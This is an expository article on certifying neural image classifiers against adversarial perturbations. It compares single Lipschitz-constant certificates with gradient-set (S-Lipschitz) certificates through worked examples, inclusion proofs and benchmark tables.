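# Certifying neural classifiers with sets of gradients instead of one global Lipschitz constant

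## How one Lipschitz constant certifies a prediction, and what it leaves out

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated region changes the class that a classifier assigns to a given input. Interest in these proofs comes from adversarial examples, which differ from an ordinary image or recording too slightly for a person to notice but which a neural network classifies differently. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can find such inputs by solving an optimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently observed the same fragility in deep image classifiers. The certificate that requires the least computation bounds the network's sensitivity by a single number, its Lipschitz constant, and divides a gap between class scores by that number.

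### Scores, margins and certificates

The classifiers at issue compute one score per class. For an input x with d coordinates (the pixel values of an image, say) the network computes scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x) and predicts the class c with the highest one. A perturbation is a vector δ added to x, and it is adversarial if x + δ receives a different class. The margin against a rival class j is the difference

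r = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

A perturbation changes the prediction only if it reduces at least one of the K − 1 margins to zero, so certification depends on how fast a margin can fall.

A certificate gives a certified region, a set of perturbations that provably do not change the prediction. The certified radius is the radius of the largest ball inside that region, and it depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least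 some fixed ε.

This differs from robustness figures obtained by attacks. An attack searches the ball for an adversarial perturbation but may miss one that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, as *LiST* (2026) states. Exact robust accuracy is hard to compute. For common ReLU networks (whose units output max(0, z)), deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial input is NP-complete, so fast certificates are useful even if they sometimes fail to certify a robust input. They must still be sound, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) defines as never certifying a non-robust input. The paper calls a certifier vacuous if it certifies no input at all.

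### From the largest gradient to a radius

A function g from inputs to numbers is L-Lipschitz, in a chosen norm, if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The smallest such L is the global Lipschitz constant of g. If x and y are restricted to a neighbourhood, such as a ball around one image, the smallest L that works there is a local Lipschitz constant. It never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller.

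For a differentiable score, the constant can be expressed in terms of gradients, which are measured in the dual norm. The dual norm of a vector v is the largest inner product v·u over all u with norm at most 1. The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of absolute values. To see why, consider an attacker who may shift every pixel by up to ε. To first order, the attacker does the most damage by shifting each pixel by ε in the harmful direction, and the effects add up to ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. In general, the dual of l_p is l_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

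The Lipschitz constant is then the largest dual norm that the gradient takes. This number suffices because the change in g from x to x + δ is the average of ∇g·δ along the straight line between them, and by the definition of the dual norm, ∇g·δ never exceeds ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. No smaller number would suffice, because at a point where the gradient has dual norm M, g changes at a rate of M per unit of distance in the direction that attains that norm. The argument needs a convex domain so that the line stays inside it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the l2 version, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the version for general p. At the kinks of ReLU networks, where no gradient exists, Weng and colleagues use one-sided directional derivatives.

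Now suppose that every class score is L-Lipschitz with the same L. Under a perturbation δ the predicted class's score falls by at most L‖δ‖ and the rival's score rises by at most L‖δ‖, so the margin is still at least r − 2L‖δ‖. It stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < r / (2L),

with r the smallest of the K − 1 margins. This ball is the constant certificate.

As an example, suppose a linear classifier on two-dimensional inputs has three classes, A, B and C, whose scores have gradients (3, 4), (0, 5) and (−3, −4). Each gradient has Euclidean length 5, so L = 5. At some input the scores are 6, 4 and 1. The classifier predicts A with a margin of 2 over B, the runner-up, so the constant certificate has radius 2/(2 × 5) = 0.2. Because the scores are linear, we can also compute the exact safe radius. The margin over B has gradient (3, −1), of length 3.16, so it first reaches zero at distance 2/3.16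 = 0.63. The margin over C is 5 and has gradient (6, 8), of length 10, so it first reaches zero at distance 5/10 = 0.5. The prediction is therefore safe out to 0.5, two and a half times the certified radius. If we measure perturbations in the l-infinity norm instead, the relevant gradient lengths are the l1 norms, which are 7, 5 and 7, and the constant certificate becomes 2/(2 × 7), or about 0.14.

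A variant of the formula replaces 2 with √2 when L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores in l2 rather than for each score separately. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove it geometrically in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The score vector lies at distance r/√2 from the nearest point at which two classes tie, and a perturbation of length ε moves that vector by at most Lε. The smaller factor does not always give a larger certificate, because the constant of the whole vector is at least as large as that of any one score. In the three-class example, the vector's constant is about 8.3, and the certificate shrinks to 0.17.

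### Obtaining a constant that is safe to divide by

Because L is in the denominator, underestimating it inflates the radius and invalidates the proof. A sound certificate therefore needs an upper bound on L, which rules out the obvious procedure of evaluating the gradient at many points and keeping the largest norm.

The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues refines that procedure. It draws random points in a ball around the input, computes the gradient of the score difference at each, and uses extreme value theory (the statistics of sample maxima) to estimate the largest gradient norm in the ball. The resulting estimate of the certified radius takes little enough computation to use on large ImageNet networks, and Weng and colleagues found it in line with the distances at which strong attacks succeed. But it does not certify a radius for any particular input. The random points can all miss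 a steep region that occupies a tiny part of the ball, so, as Fazlyab and colleagues note, the method does not guarantee an upper bound.

Software designed to compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can also return a value that is too low. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that a published certifier computed Lipschitz constants incorrectly for networks with very small weights. They trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last, which leaves the network's true sensitivity essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at l2 radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test inputs it had certified. Separately,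 power iteration, a common routine for estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector, converges from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate.

The standard upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. This holds because applying an L₁-Lipschitz function and then an L₂-Lipschitz one stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁L₂. In the l2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, and the constant of ReLU is 1, so the bound for a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms.

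The product of the layer norms is loose because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Consider a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that halves the first and doubles the second. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a product above a million and leave the true constant at 1, and adding a ReLU between the layers would not change either figure. Trained networks show some of the same effect. For MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues report true constants very close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, and they describe the bounds from multiplying layer norms as trivial. Their semidefinite program gives much tighter bounds, but its most accurate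 form is already intractable for modestly large networks, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

### Networks built to have constant 1

Building the network from orthogonal matrices keeps the product from being loose. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves every length, so its spectral norm is exactly 1, and it has no most-stretched direction that could fail to line up with the next layer's. A network of such layers with 1-Lipschitz activations has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction.

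Brau and colleagues group the methods by where each one imposes the constraint. Parseval networks add a penalty to the training loss that pulls each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, which brings W close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee orthogonality. In parameterised layers, training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by a fixed function of θ whose norm is always at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any θ. A more recent approach changes the optimiser so that every update keeps the weight matrices orthogonal.

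With L known in advance, certification takes very little computation. One forward pass yields the scores, the two highest give the margin, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, with no need to search around the input or run a solver. The difficult part is training, which has to produce large margins while limiting how steeply scores may vary. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An unconstrained ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on this image, but the margin falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. Margins are therefore not comparable between networks whose Lipschitz constants differ or are unknown.

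*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the state of the art against l2 perturbations. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Among deterministic methods, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies in its comparisons, which include BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). All figures below are for l2 perturbations.

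| Dataset | l2 radius | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, certified | LipNeXt, unperturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 27.2% | 28.3% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 22.4% | 41.0% |

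The radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers, a perturbation of l2 length 36/255, spread evenly, changes each number by about two thirds of one grey level (out of 255). LipNeXt's lead is also uneven. On ImageNet at 36/255 it beats BRONet by half a point, with two billion parameters against 86 million, although BRONet used extra images from a generative model and LipNeXt did not. Both networks used generated images for the CIFAR results. The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, and the one trained for the larger radius loses 16 points of ordinary accuracy. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced numerical precision, so the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

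*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that a learner free to choose any Lipschitz function can always find one whose decision boundary a single Lipschitz constant certifies tightly. In practice, however, the rigid Lipschitz constraint often prevents a network from reaching the margins that certification requires, according to *LiST*.

### What the single number discards

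Reducing all of a network's gradients to their largest norm discards information. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras et al., 2023) avoids this reduction by generalising Lipschitz continuity to S-Lipschitz classifiers, in which a set of gradients S replaces the constant. The three-class example shows what such a set can retain.

Moving the input along (1, 3) leaves the margin over B unchanged and raises the margin over C, so no step in that direction, however long, changes the prediction. The constant certificate still extends only 0.2 in that direction, as it does in every other. Its region is always a ball of the chosen norm, because the length of a gradient contains no information about which coordinates affect the score.

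The Lipschitz constant also leaves out the sign of a perturbation. A step of length 0.5 along (−0.6, −0.8) makes C's score equal to A's, while the opposite step, along (0.6, 0.8), raises A's margin over both rivals. A norm assigns v and −v the same length, so the certificate must treat the step that strengthens the prediction as if it were the one that eliminates A's margin over C.

The factor of 2 in the constant certificate treats every pair of classes alike, as if the predicted class's score fell at the full rate L while the other's rose at the full rate L. This is accurate for A and C, whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions. But the gradients of A and B largely agree, so most perturbations move both scores together, and the margin changes at a rate of at most 3.16 rather than 10. The greater threat to the prediction in the example is C, even though it has the lowest score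 of the three. Using a separate constant for each pair of classes accounts for these differences and recovers the full radius of 0.5 in the example, although the certified region is still a ball. These constants take little compute. Tobler and colleagues multiply the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final weight matrix.

The global constant also ignores where each gradient occurs. Suppose the example's input lies near the origin, and we add the term 20·max(0, x₁ − 100) to A's score. This term is zero unless the first coordinate exceeds 100, so the scores near the input stay the same. But far away A's gradient is now (23, 4), which raises the global constant from 5 to 23.3 and reduces the certified radius at the input from 0.2 to 0.04. A local Lipschitz constant avoids this by covering only a ball of radius R around the input.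 Weng and colleagues certify a radius equal to the margin divided by the local constant of the score difference, capped at R because the bound holds only inside the ball. A larger R raises the cap but includes more gradients, which may raise the constant, and the computation has to be repeated for every input.

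## From a set of gradients to a certified region

Even with a local constant, the certified region is a ball. Petrov and colleagues instead bound how much a function can change under a given perturbation δ, using only the fact that all its gradients lie in a set S. This bound depends on the direction and sign of δ, and the certified region consists of the perturbations for which the bound is below the margin.

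### The support function and S-Lipschitz functions

The support function of a bounded set S is

ρ_S(δ) = the largest value of s·δ over all members s of S,

or the least upper bound of those values if no member attains it. To picture it for a δ of length 1, take a line perpendicular to δ and slide it in the direction of δ until it is about to leave S altogether. The distance from the origin to the line in that last position is ρ_S(δ), with a minus sign if the line has not yet reached the origin.

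In the three-class example above, the scores of A, B and C have gradients (3, 4), (0, 5) and (−3, −4). If S contains these three vectors, ρ_S is 5 in the direction (0, 1), 4 in the direction (0, −1), and 3 in both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). It is 0 in the direction (0.8, −0.6), so no score rises in that direction. The constant L = 5 allows every score to rise by 5 per unit of distance in all of these directions.

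Doubling δ doubles ρ_S(δ), as it would for a norm, but reversing δ can give a different value. ρ_S(δ) can also be negative, so unlike a norm, it can express a guaranteed decrease in the function. For example, if S contains only (0, 5), then ρ_S is −5 in the direction (0, −1), so the function must fall by at least 5 per unit of distance in that direction.

A function f is S-Lipschitz if

f(y) − f(x) ≤ ρ_S(y − x) for every pair of inputs x and y.

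Petrov and colleagues add a lower bound, −ρ_S(x − y) ≤ f(y) − f(x), but this is the same inequality with x and y exchanged. In one dimension, the definition limits the slope separately in each direction. If S is the interval [−1, 3], the function can rise no more steeply than 3 and fall no more steeply than 1 as the input increases, so its graph lies between the lines of slope −1 and 3 through any of its points. Weng and colleagues draw the region allowed by an ordinary Lipschitz constant L as a double cone with slopes L and −L. Covering [−1, 3] requires L = 3, which also allows a slope of −3.

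If S is the set of all vectors with dual norm at most L, then ρ_S(δ) = L‖δ‖, and the definition reduces to ordinary Lipschitz continuity with constant L.

### Why gradients in S bound the change

Suppose f has a continuous gradient, and that this gradient lies in S at every input. Move from x to x + δ along the straight line x + tδ, with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate ∇f(x + tδ)·δ as t increases, so

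f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt.

Every gradient in the integral belongs to S, so the integrand never exceeds ρ_S(δ). Since the interval of integration has length 1, the integral doesn't exceed ρ_S(δ) either. This proves that f is S-Lipschitz.

The earlier proof for an ordinary Lipschitz constant takes one more step. It applies Hölder's inequality to bound the inner product of the gradient and the perturbation by the product of their norms, which discards the angle between them.

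Petrov and colleagues assume for simplicity that the scores are differentiable, and note that their results also hold for continuous functions that lack a gradient at finitely many points. A ReLU network with more than one input dimension typically has kinks along whole surfaces, so it needs a separate argument.

The implication also runs backwards. Suppose f is differentiable and S-Lipschitz, and take a short step of length h in a direction v. The definition gives f(x + hv) − f(x) ≤ hρ_S(v). Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

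∇f(x)·v ≤ ρ_S(v) for every direction v.

So ∇f(x) must lie in the closed convex hull of S, the smallest closed convex set that contains S. If it didn't, a line or hyperplane would separate it from the hull, and the inequality would fail in the direction perpendicular to that line or hyperplane. Petrov and colleagues state the result for the convex hull without closing it, which is slightly too strong. For example, f(x) = x is S-Lipschitz for the open interval S = (0, 1), but its slope of 1 lies outside that interval.

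Replacing S with its convex hull therefore leaves the support function unchanged, because s·δ is linear in s, and its value at a weighted average of several vectors can't exceed the largest value it takes at those vectors. This saves work when the hull has few corners. If the gradients fill a triangle, for example, its three corners determine ρ_S. It also limits the method, because two functions whose gradient sets have the same hull receive the same bound, even if one has only the extreme gradients and the other has all those in between as well.

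### The polar set

Given a margin r > 0, the polar set of radius r contains the perturbations at which the support function is at most r:

(S)^r = {δ : ρ_S(δ) ≤ r}.

If f is S-Lipschitz, no perturbation in this set raises f by more than r. Each member s of S excludes the perturbations with s·δ > r, which lie beyond a line perpendicular to s at distance r/‖s‖₂ from the origin. The longer the gradient, the closer this line is to the origin. If no gradient in S has a positive component along some direction, the region is unbounded in that direction.

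With r = 2, the cuts for the example's three gradients all lie at distance 0.4. The cuts for A and C are parallel, because their gradients point in opposite directions, and they leave a band 0.8 wide. The cut for B closes one end of the band. The other end, towards (0.8, −0.6), is open, so a perturbation of any length in that direction raises no score by more than 2.

A polar set is always convex and contains the zero perturbation, because each half-plane that remains after a cut has both properties. The true safe region around an input need not be convex. When it isn't, a certificate of this kind must leave out some safe perturbations, however exactly S describes the gradients.

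If S is the dual-norm ball of radius L, its polar set is the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ r/L. Taking the polar set therefore plays the same role as dividing by L does in the constant certificate.

### Class-wise and uniform certificates

So far S has described one function, but a prediction depends on differences between scores. Let S_c contain the gradients of the predicted class's score f_c, let S_j contain those of a rival class's score f_j, and let r_j = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the margin. Under a perturbation δ, the rival's score rises by at most ρ_{S_j}(δ), and the predicted class's score falls by at most ρ_{S_c}(−δ), which equals the support function of −S_c at δ. The margin therefore stays positive if ρ_{S_j}(δ) + ρ_{S_c}(−δ) < r_j.

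The two amounts add up to the support function of S_j ⊕ (−S_c), which contains every difference between a gradient of f_j and a gradient of f_c. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B contains every a + b with a from A and b from B. If A is a square and B is a small disc, A ⊕ B is the region the disc covers as its centre moves over the whole square, which is a larger square with rounded corners. Because a and b vary independently, the largest value of (a + b)·δ is the largest a·δ plus the largest b·δ, so the support function of A ⊕ B is the sum of the support functions of A and B.

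To keep the prediction, δ must pass this test against every rival. The certified region is the intersection

Q = the perturbations that lie in (S_j ⊕ −S_c)^{r_j} for every rival j.

This is the class-wise certificate, Theorem 1 of Petrov and colleagues. A perturbation inside any one set in the intersection cannot make the corresponding class j overtake class c, whatever happens to the other scores. If each S_j is a dual-norm ball of radius L_j, the region becomes a ball whose radius is the smallest value of r_j/(L_j + L_c). *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) describes that formula as the standard Lipschitz-based robust radius.

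The uniform certificate uses a single set S that contains the gradients of all the scores, together with the smallest margin r:

Q = (S ⊕ −S)^r.

If S is convex and symmetric about the origin, then S ⊕ (−S) is S scaled by a factor of two, so for a dual-norm ball the formula gives the constant certificate r/(2L). S ⊕ (−S) is symmetric about the origin even when S is not. The uniform region is therefore always symmetric, so whenever it certifies a perturbation, it also certifies the opposite one.

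The earlier example shows how much this can shrink the certified region. Moving along (1, 3) never changes the prediction of A. The class-wise sets contain one difference each, (−3, 1) for B and (−6, −8) for C, with margins 2 and 5. Their inner products with (1, 3) are 0 and −30, so the class-wise certificate covers the entire ray. The constant certificate stopped at 0.2, and the uniform certificate stops at 0.21 because its set also contains (6, 8), which is A's gradient minus C's. That difference describes A's score rising relative to C's, which matters only at inputs where the classifier predicts C.

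None of these regions depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the gradient sets and the margins by 10, so the polar sets stay the same.

### Two linear scores, and the tie at the boundary

Petrov and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with scores f₁(x) = x − 1 and f₂(x) = −x + 1. At x = −1 the scores are −2 and 2, so the classifier predicts class 2 with a margin of 4. Each gradient set has one member, 1 for the first score and −1 for the second, so the only gradient difference is 1 − (−1) = 2. The class-wise condition is 2δ ≤ 4, which certifies every perturbation δ ≤ 2, including all negative ones. This is correct because moving left increases the margin.

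The uniform set is {−1, 1}. Its differences are −2, 0 and 2, which give the interval [−2, 2]. The constant certificate is the same interval, because both scores have Lipschitz constant 1 and 4/(2 × 1) = 2. In this example, using sets of gradients improves on the constant certificate only if each class has its own set.

The perturbation δ = 2 moves the input to x = 1, where both scores are 0, so whether the prediction stays the same depends on how the classifier breaks ties. The proof of Theorem 1 requires the support function to be strictly less than the margin, but the polar set in its statement also allows equality. Weng and colleagues also allow equality in their radius. A sound implementation should use the strict inequality, which removes only the boundary of the region. The intervals below are written as closed, following the convention of Petrov and colleagues, but this correction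 applies to them too.

### Three equal sectors

A second example from the same paper has a two-dimensional input and three linear scores, with gradients

v₁ = (0, 1), v₂ = (√3/2, −1/2) and v₃ = (−√3/2, −1/2).

These vectors have Euclidean length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the classifier divides the plane into three equal sectors. At the input (2, 0) the scores are 0, 1.732 and −1.732, so the classifier predicts class 2, with a margin of 1.732 over class 1 and 3.464 over class 3.

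The radius of a constant certificate depends on the norm and on how the certificate combines the classes. The last column below uses the length of each gradient difference, v₁ − v₂ and v₃ − v₂, instead of the separate lengths of the two gradients. Class 1 determines the radius in every case.

| Norm for perturbations | Uniform constant | Class-wise constants | Class-difference constants |
|---|---|---|---|
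| l1 | 0.866 | 0.928 | 1.155 |
| l2 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| l-infinity | 0.634 | 0.732 | 0.732 |

Separate constants for the classes don't help in the l2 norm, because all three gradients have the same Euclidean length, but they do help in the other two norms. For l1 perturbations, for example, the relevant length is the largest absolute coordinate, which is 1 for v₁ but 0.866 for v₂ and v₃.

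The uniform set certificate is a regular hexagon with corners at (±1, ±0.577) and (0, ±1.155). The three gradients have six nonzero differences, each of length 1.732, so with a margin of 1.732 each difference gives one side of the hexagon, at distance 1 from the origin. The hexagon contains all the uniform and class-wise balls in the table but excludes most of the safe perturbations. For instance, a step of (2, 0) raises the margin over both rivals, but the constraint δ₁ ≤ 1 rules it out. That constraint comes from v₂ − v₃, which describes class 2 gaining on class 3.

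The class-wise certificate uses only v₁ − v₂ and v₃ − v₂, each with its own margin, which leaves two conditions:

−δ₁/2 + (√3/2)δ₂ ≤ 1 and −δ₁/2 ≤ 1.

These conditions describe a wedge with its tip at δ = (−2, 0), the perturbation that moves the input to the origin. The wedge is exactly the sector of class 2, shifted so that the input lies at zero. The certificate therefore covers every input that receives the same prediction, and the certified region extends without limit along directions such as (1, 0) and (0, −1). Petrov and colleagues print the margin for the second condition as r₂, which would be the margin of class 2 over itself, but their result is the one for r₃, the margin over class 3.

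A norm-based certificate can't describe this wedge. The wedge's nearest edge is at Euclidean distance 1, so no l2 ball with a radius above 1 fits inside, and the class-difference constant in the table already certifies radius 1. Here the set certificate adds only perturbations outside that ball.

### Taking the difference of two scores at the same input

The class-wise certificate is exact in both examples because each score has only one gradient. With nonlinear scores it can overstate the risk, because the set S_j ⊕ (−S_c) pairs every gradient of the rival's score with every gradient of the predicted class's score, even if the two occur at inputs far apart. Under any perturbation, both scores change as the input moves along the same line, so only differences between gradients at the same input matter.

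The class-difference certificate collects exactly those. Let S_{j−c} contain the gradients of the single function f_j − f_c. At the original input this function equals −r_j, and under a perturbation δ it rises by at most the support function of S_{j−c} at δ. The rival therefore stays behind as long as that value is less than r_j, and the certified region is

Q = the perturbations that lie in (S_{j−c})^{r_j} for every rival j.

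Petrov and colleagues state this as their Theorem 2 and illustrate it with two scores that each have a kink at x = 3. The score f₁ equals 0.1x + 0.7 for x ≤ 3 and 1.1x − 2.3 for x > 3. The score f₂ equals 0.3x + 0.1 for x ≤ 3 and 1.3x − 2.9 for x > 3.

At x = 2 the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, so the classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.2. The slopes of f₁ are 0.1 and 1.1, and those of f₂ are 0.3 and 1.3. Subtracting every slope of f₁ from every slope of f₂ gives 0.2 (twice), −0.8 and 1.2. The largest difference, 1.2, limits δ to at most 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.167, and the negative difference, −0.8, limits it to at least −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. The class-wise certificate is [−0.25, 0.167].

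The value 1.2 combines the slope of f₂ beyond the kink with the slope of f₁ before it, but no input has both slopes. At each input away from the kink, the slopes differ by 0.2, and f₂ − f₁ is the straight line 0.2x − 0.6. The class-difference condition is therefore 0.2δ ≤ 0.2, which certifies every δ up to 1. This certificate is exact because at δ = 1 the input reaches x = 3, where the scores tie.

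Both scores in the example consist of a straight line plus the same term, max(0, x − 3). Adding the same function to every score doesn't change the margins, predictions or class-difference sets, but it can enlarge the class-wise sets without limit. If the common term were 100·max(0, x − 3), the class-wise certificate would shrink to about 0.002 on either side, while the class-difference certificate would still cover everything up to 1. A classifier's individual scores can therefore be very steep without making its predictions fragile.

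Bounding the difference directly predates gradient sets. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a certificate using the largest norm of ∇f_c − ∇f_j in a ball around the input, which they call the local cross-Lipschitz constant. Their proof integrates the gradient difference along the segment before applying Hölder's inequality. They also explain why bounding each score separately is weaker. The norm of a difference is at most the sum of the two norms, so small constants for the individual scores imply a small constant for their difference, but the difference can have a small constant even when the individual scores have large ones.

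Hein and Andriushchenko computed their bound for kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. They report local constants up to eight times smaller than those obtained from global constants for the separate scores. This reduction comes from both restricting the gradients to a ball and subtracting them before taking the norm, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using class differences. They also show that the bound is attained for linear classifiers, which is why the last column of the table above gives the largest possible ball in each norm.

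A year later, Weng and colleagues restated this result with a shorter proof and also allowed a global Lipschitz constant. Petrov and colleagues credit them for the constant version and replace the constant with a set of gradients.

The set S can also be local. The integral involves only the inputs between x and x + δ, so it is enough for S to contain the gradients at inputs in some convex neighbourhood of x. The certificate then holds for perturbations that pass the polar-set test and keep the input inside that neighbourhood.

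The class-difference certificate requires more sets than the others. For a classifier with K classes, the uniform certificate uses one set and the class-wise certificate uses K, while the class-difference certificate uses one for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of classes, or 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Certifying a single input involves only the K − 1 pairs that include the predicted class. Once the sets are finite lists of vectors, testing a perturbation takes one inner product per vector.

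### Which certificates contain which

Regions of different shapes cannot be ranked by radius. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021), a study of certificates that extend farther in some directions than in others, proposes that one certificate is superior to another if its region strictly contains the other's. Two certificates cannot be ranked this way if each covers perturbations that the other misses.

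Enlarging S can only raise its support function, so it can only shrink the polar set. Reducing the margin also shrinks the polar set. Every gradient of f_j − f_c is a gradient of f_j minus a gradient of f_c, so S_{j−c} lies inside S_j ⊕ (−S_c), which lies inside S ⊕ (−S). The uniform certificate also uses the smallest margin for every rival. The class-difference region therefore contains the class-wise region, which contains the uniform one. The three kinds of constant certificate follow the same order.

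Each set certificate also contains the constant certificate of the same kind. If L_j is the largest dual norm of any gradient in S_j, then S_j lies inside the dual-norm ball of radius L_j, and replacing the set with the ball cannot enlarge the region. This holds for every norm. Petrov and colleagues illustrate it with an irregular set of gradients in the plane, whose largest l1, l2 and l-infinity norms are 1.5, 1.12 and 1. With a margin of 1, the uniform constant certificates are an l-infinity ball of radius 0.33, an l2 ball of radius 0.45 and an l1 ball of radius 0.5. The uniform set certificate contains all three balls, and computing it doesn't require choosing a norm.

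For the pair of scores with a common kink, the six certificates at x = 2 are:

| | Uniform | Class-wise | Class-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | [−0.077, 0.077] | [−0.083, 0.083] | [−1, 1] |
| Set | [−0.167, 0.167] | [−0.25, 0.167] | everything up to 1 |

The regions grow from left to right and from top to bottom, as the inclusions imply. Across the diagonal, however, the class-difference constant certifies [−1, 1], while the class-wise set certifies only [−0.25, 0.167]. A single constant can therefore certify a larger region than a full set of gradients if the constant is for the difference of two scores and the set treats each score separately. Petrov and colleagues write at one point that their class-wise and uniform certificates are larger than any Lipschitz certificate. Their proof compares a set only with constants of the same kind, and the wider claim is false in their own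 example.

In the three-sector example, by contrast, the class-wise set certifies an unbounded wedge, while every constant certifies only a bounded ball. Neither the l1 ball of radius 1.155 nor the hexagon from the same example contains the other, since the ball extends past the hexagon at (1.155, 0) and the hexagon's corner at (1, 0.577) lies outside the ball. For a nonlinear classifier, replacing separate constants with a constant for each score difference may therefore bring a larger gain than replacing them with class-wise sets. Of the six certified regions, only the one from the class-difference set always contains all the others.

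### Use since 2023

No later paper appears to have used or extended S-Lipschitzness. Certification research still mostly uses norms, as do the 2026 surveys by Luo and colleagues and Brau and colleagues.

Class-difference constants remain in use. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) starts from a Lipschitz constant for the difference of two scores and tightens it by fixing one of the two inputs at x. For tanh, the global constant is 1, but the constant with one input fixed at x = 2 is below 0.582. The paper then derives another bound from the gradient of the score difference at x and a limit on how quickly that gradient can change. This bound on the score difference keeps the gradient at x as a vector, but the resulting certificate is again a radius.

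Separate work has also continued on regions other than balls. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) certifies a stretched, ellipsoid-like region by adding different amounts of noise to different coordinates. It notes that the largest ball inside this region leaves out some perturbations that the guarantee covers. The chosen noise determines the region's shape, whereas the classifier's gradients determine the shape of an S-Lipschitz certificate.

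## The gradient set of a ReLU network, over all inputs and near one input

To apply the class-difference certificate to a ReLU network, we need the gradients of h = f_j − f_c, the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. This difference is itself the output of a ReLU network with the same hidden units as the classifier. That network's final weights are row j of the classifier's last weight matrix minus row c.

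A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show most of what can happen:

h(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂) − 1.

At the origin both ReLU terms are zero, so h = −1 and the margin is r = 1. A perturbation δ leaves the prediction unchanged as long as 2 max(0, δ₁ − 1) + max(0, δ₂) < 1. The smallest perturbation that violates this condition is (0, 1), which has l2 norm 1.

### Activation patterns

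A hidden unit is on at an input if its ReLU receives a positive number, and off if it receives a negative one. The activation pattern lists which units are on. Among inputs with the same pattern, each ReLU multiplies what it receives by a fixed 1 or 0, so the whole network is linear up to a constant. Its gradient there is

W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … c,

where the W's are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, c holds the final weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, also write this as a sum over paths. To obtain the partial derivative for one input coordinate, take every path from that coordinate to the output that passes only through units that are on, multiply the weights along each path, and add up the products.

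The example has four patterns, one for each combination of x₁ above or below 1 and x₂ above or below 0. Their gradients are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1).

A network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so its gradient set is finite and the convex hull of that set is a polytope. The support function is the largest of finitely many inner products, and each corner of the polytope contributes at most one flat side to the certified region. In the example the hull is a rectangle. The corner (0, 0) imposes no condition, and the other three require 2δ₁ < 1, δ₂ < 1 and 2δ₁ + δ₂ < 1. Together these amount to

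2 max(0, δ₁) + max(0, δ₂) < 1.

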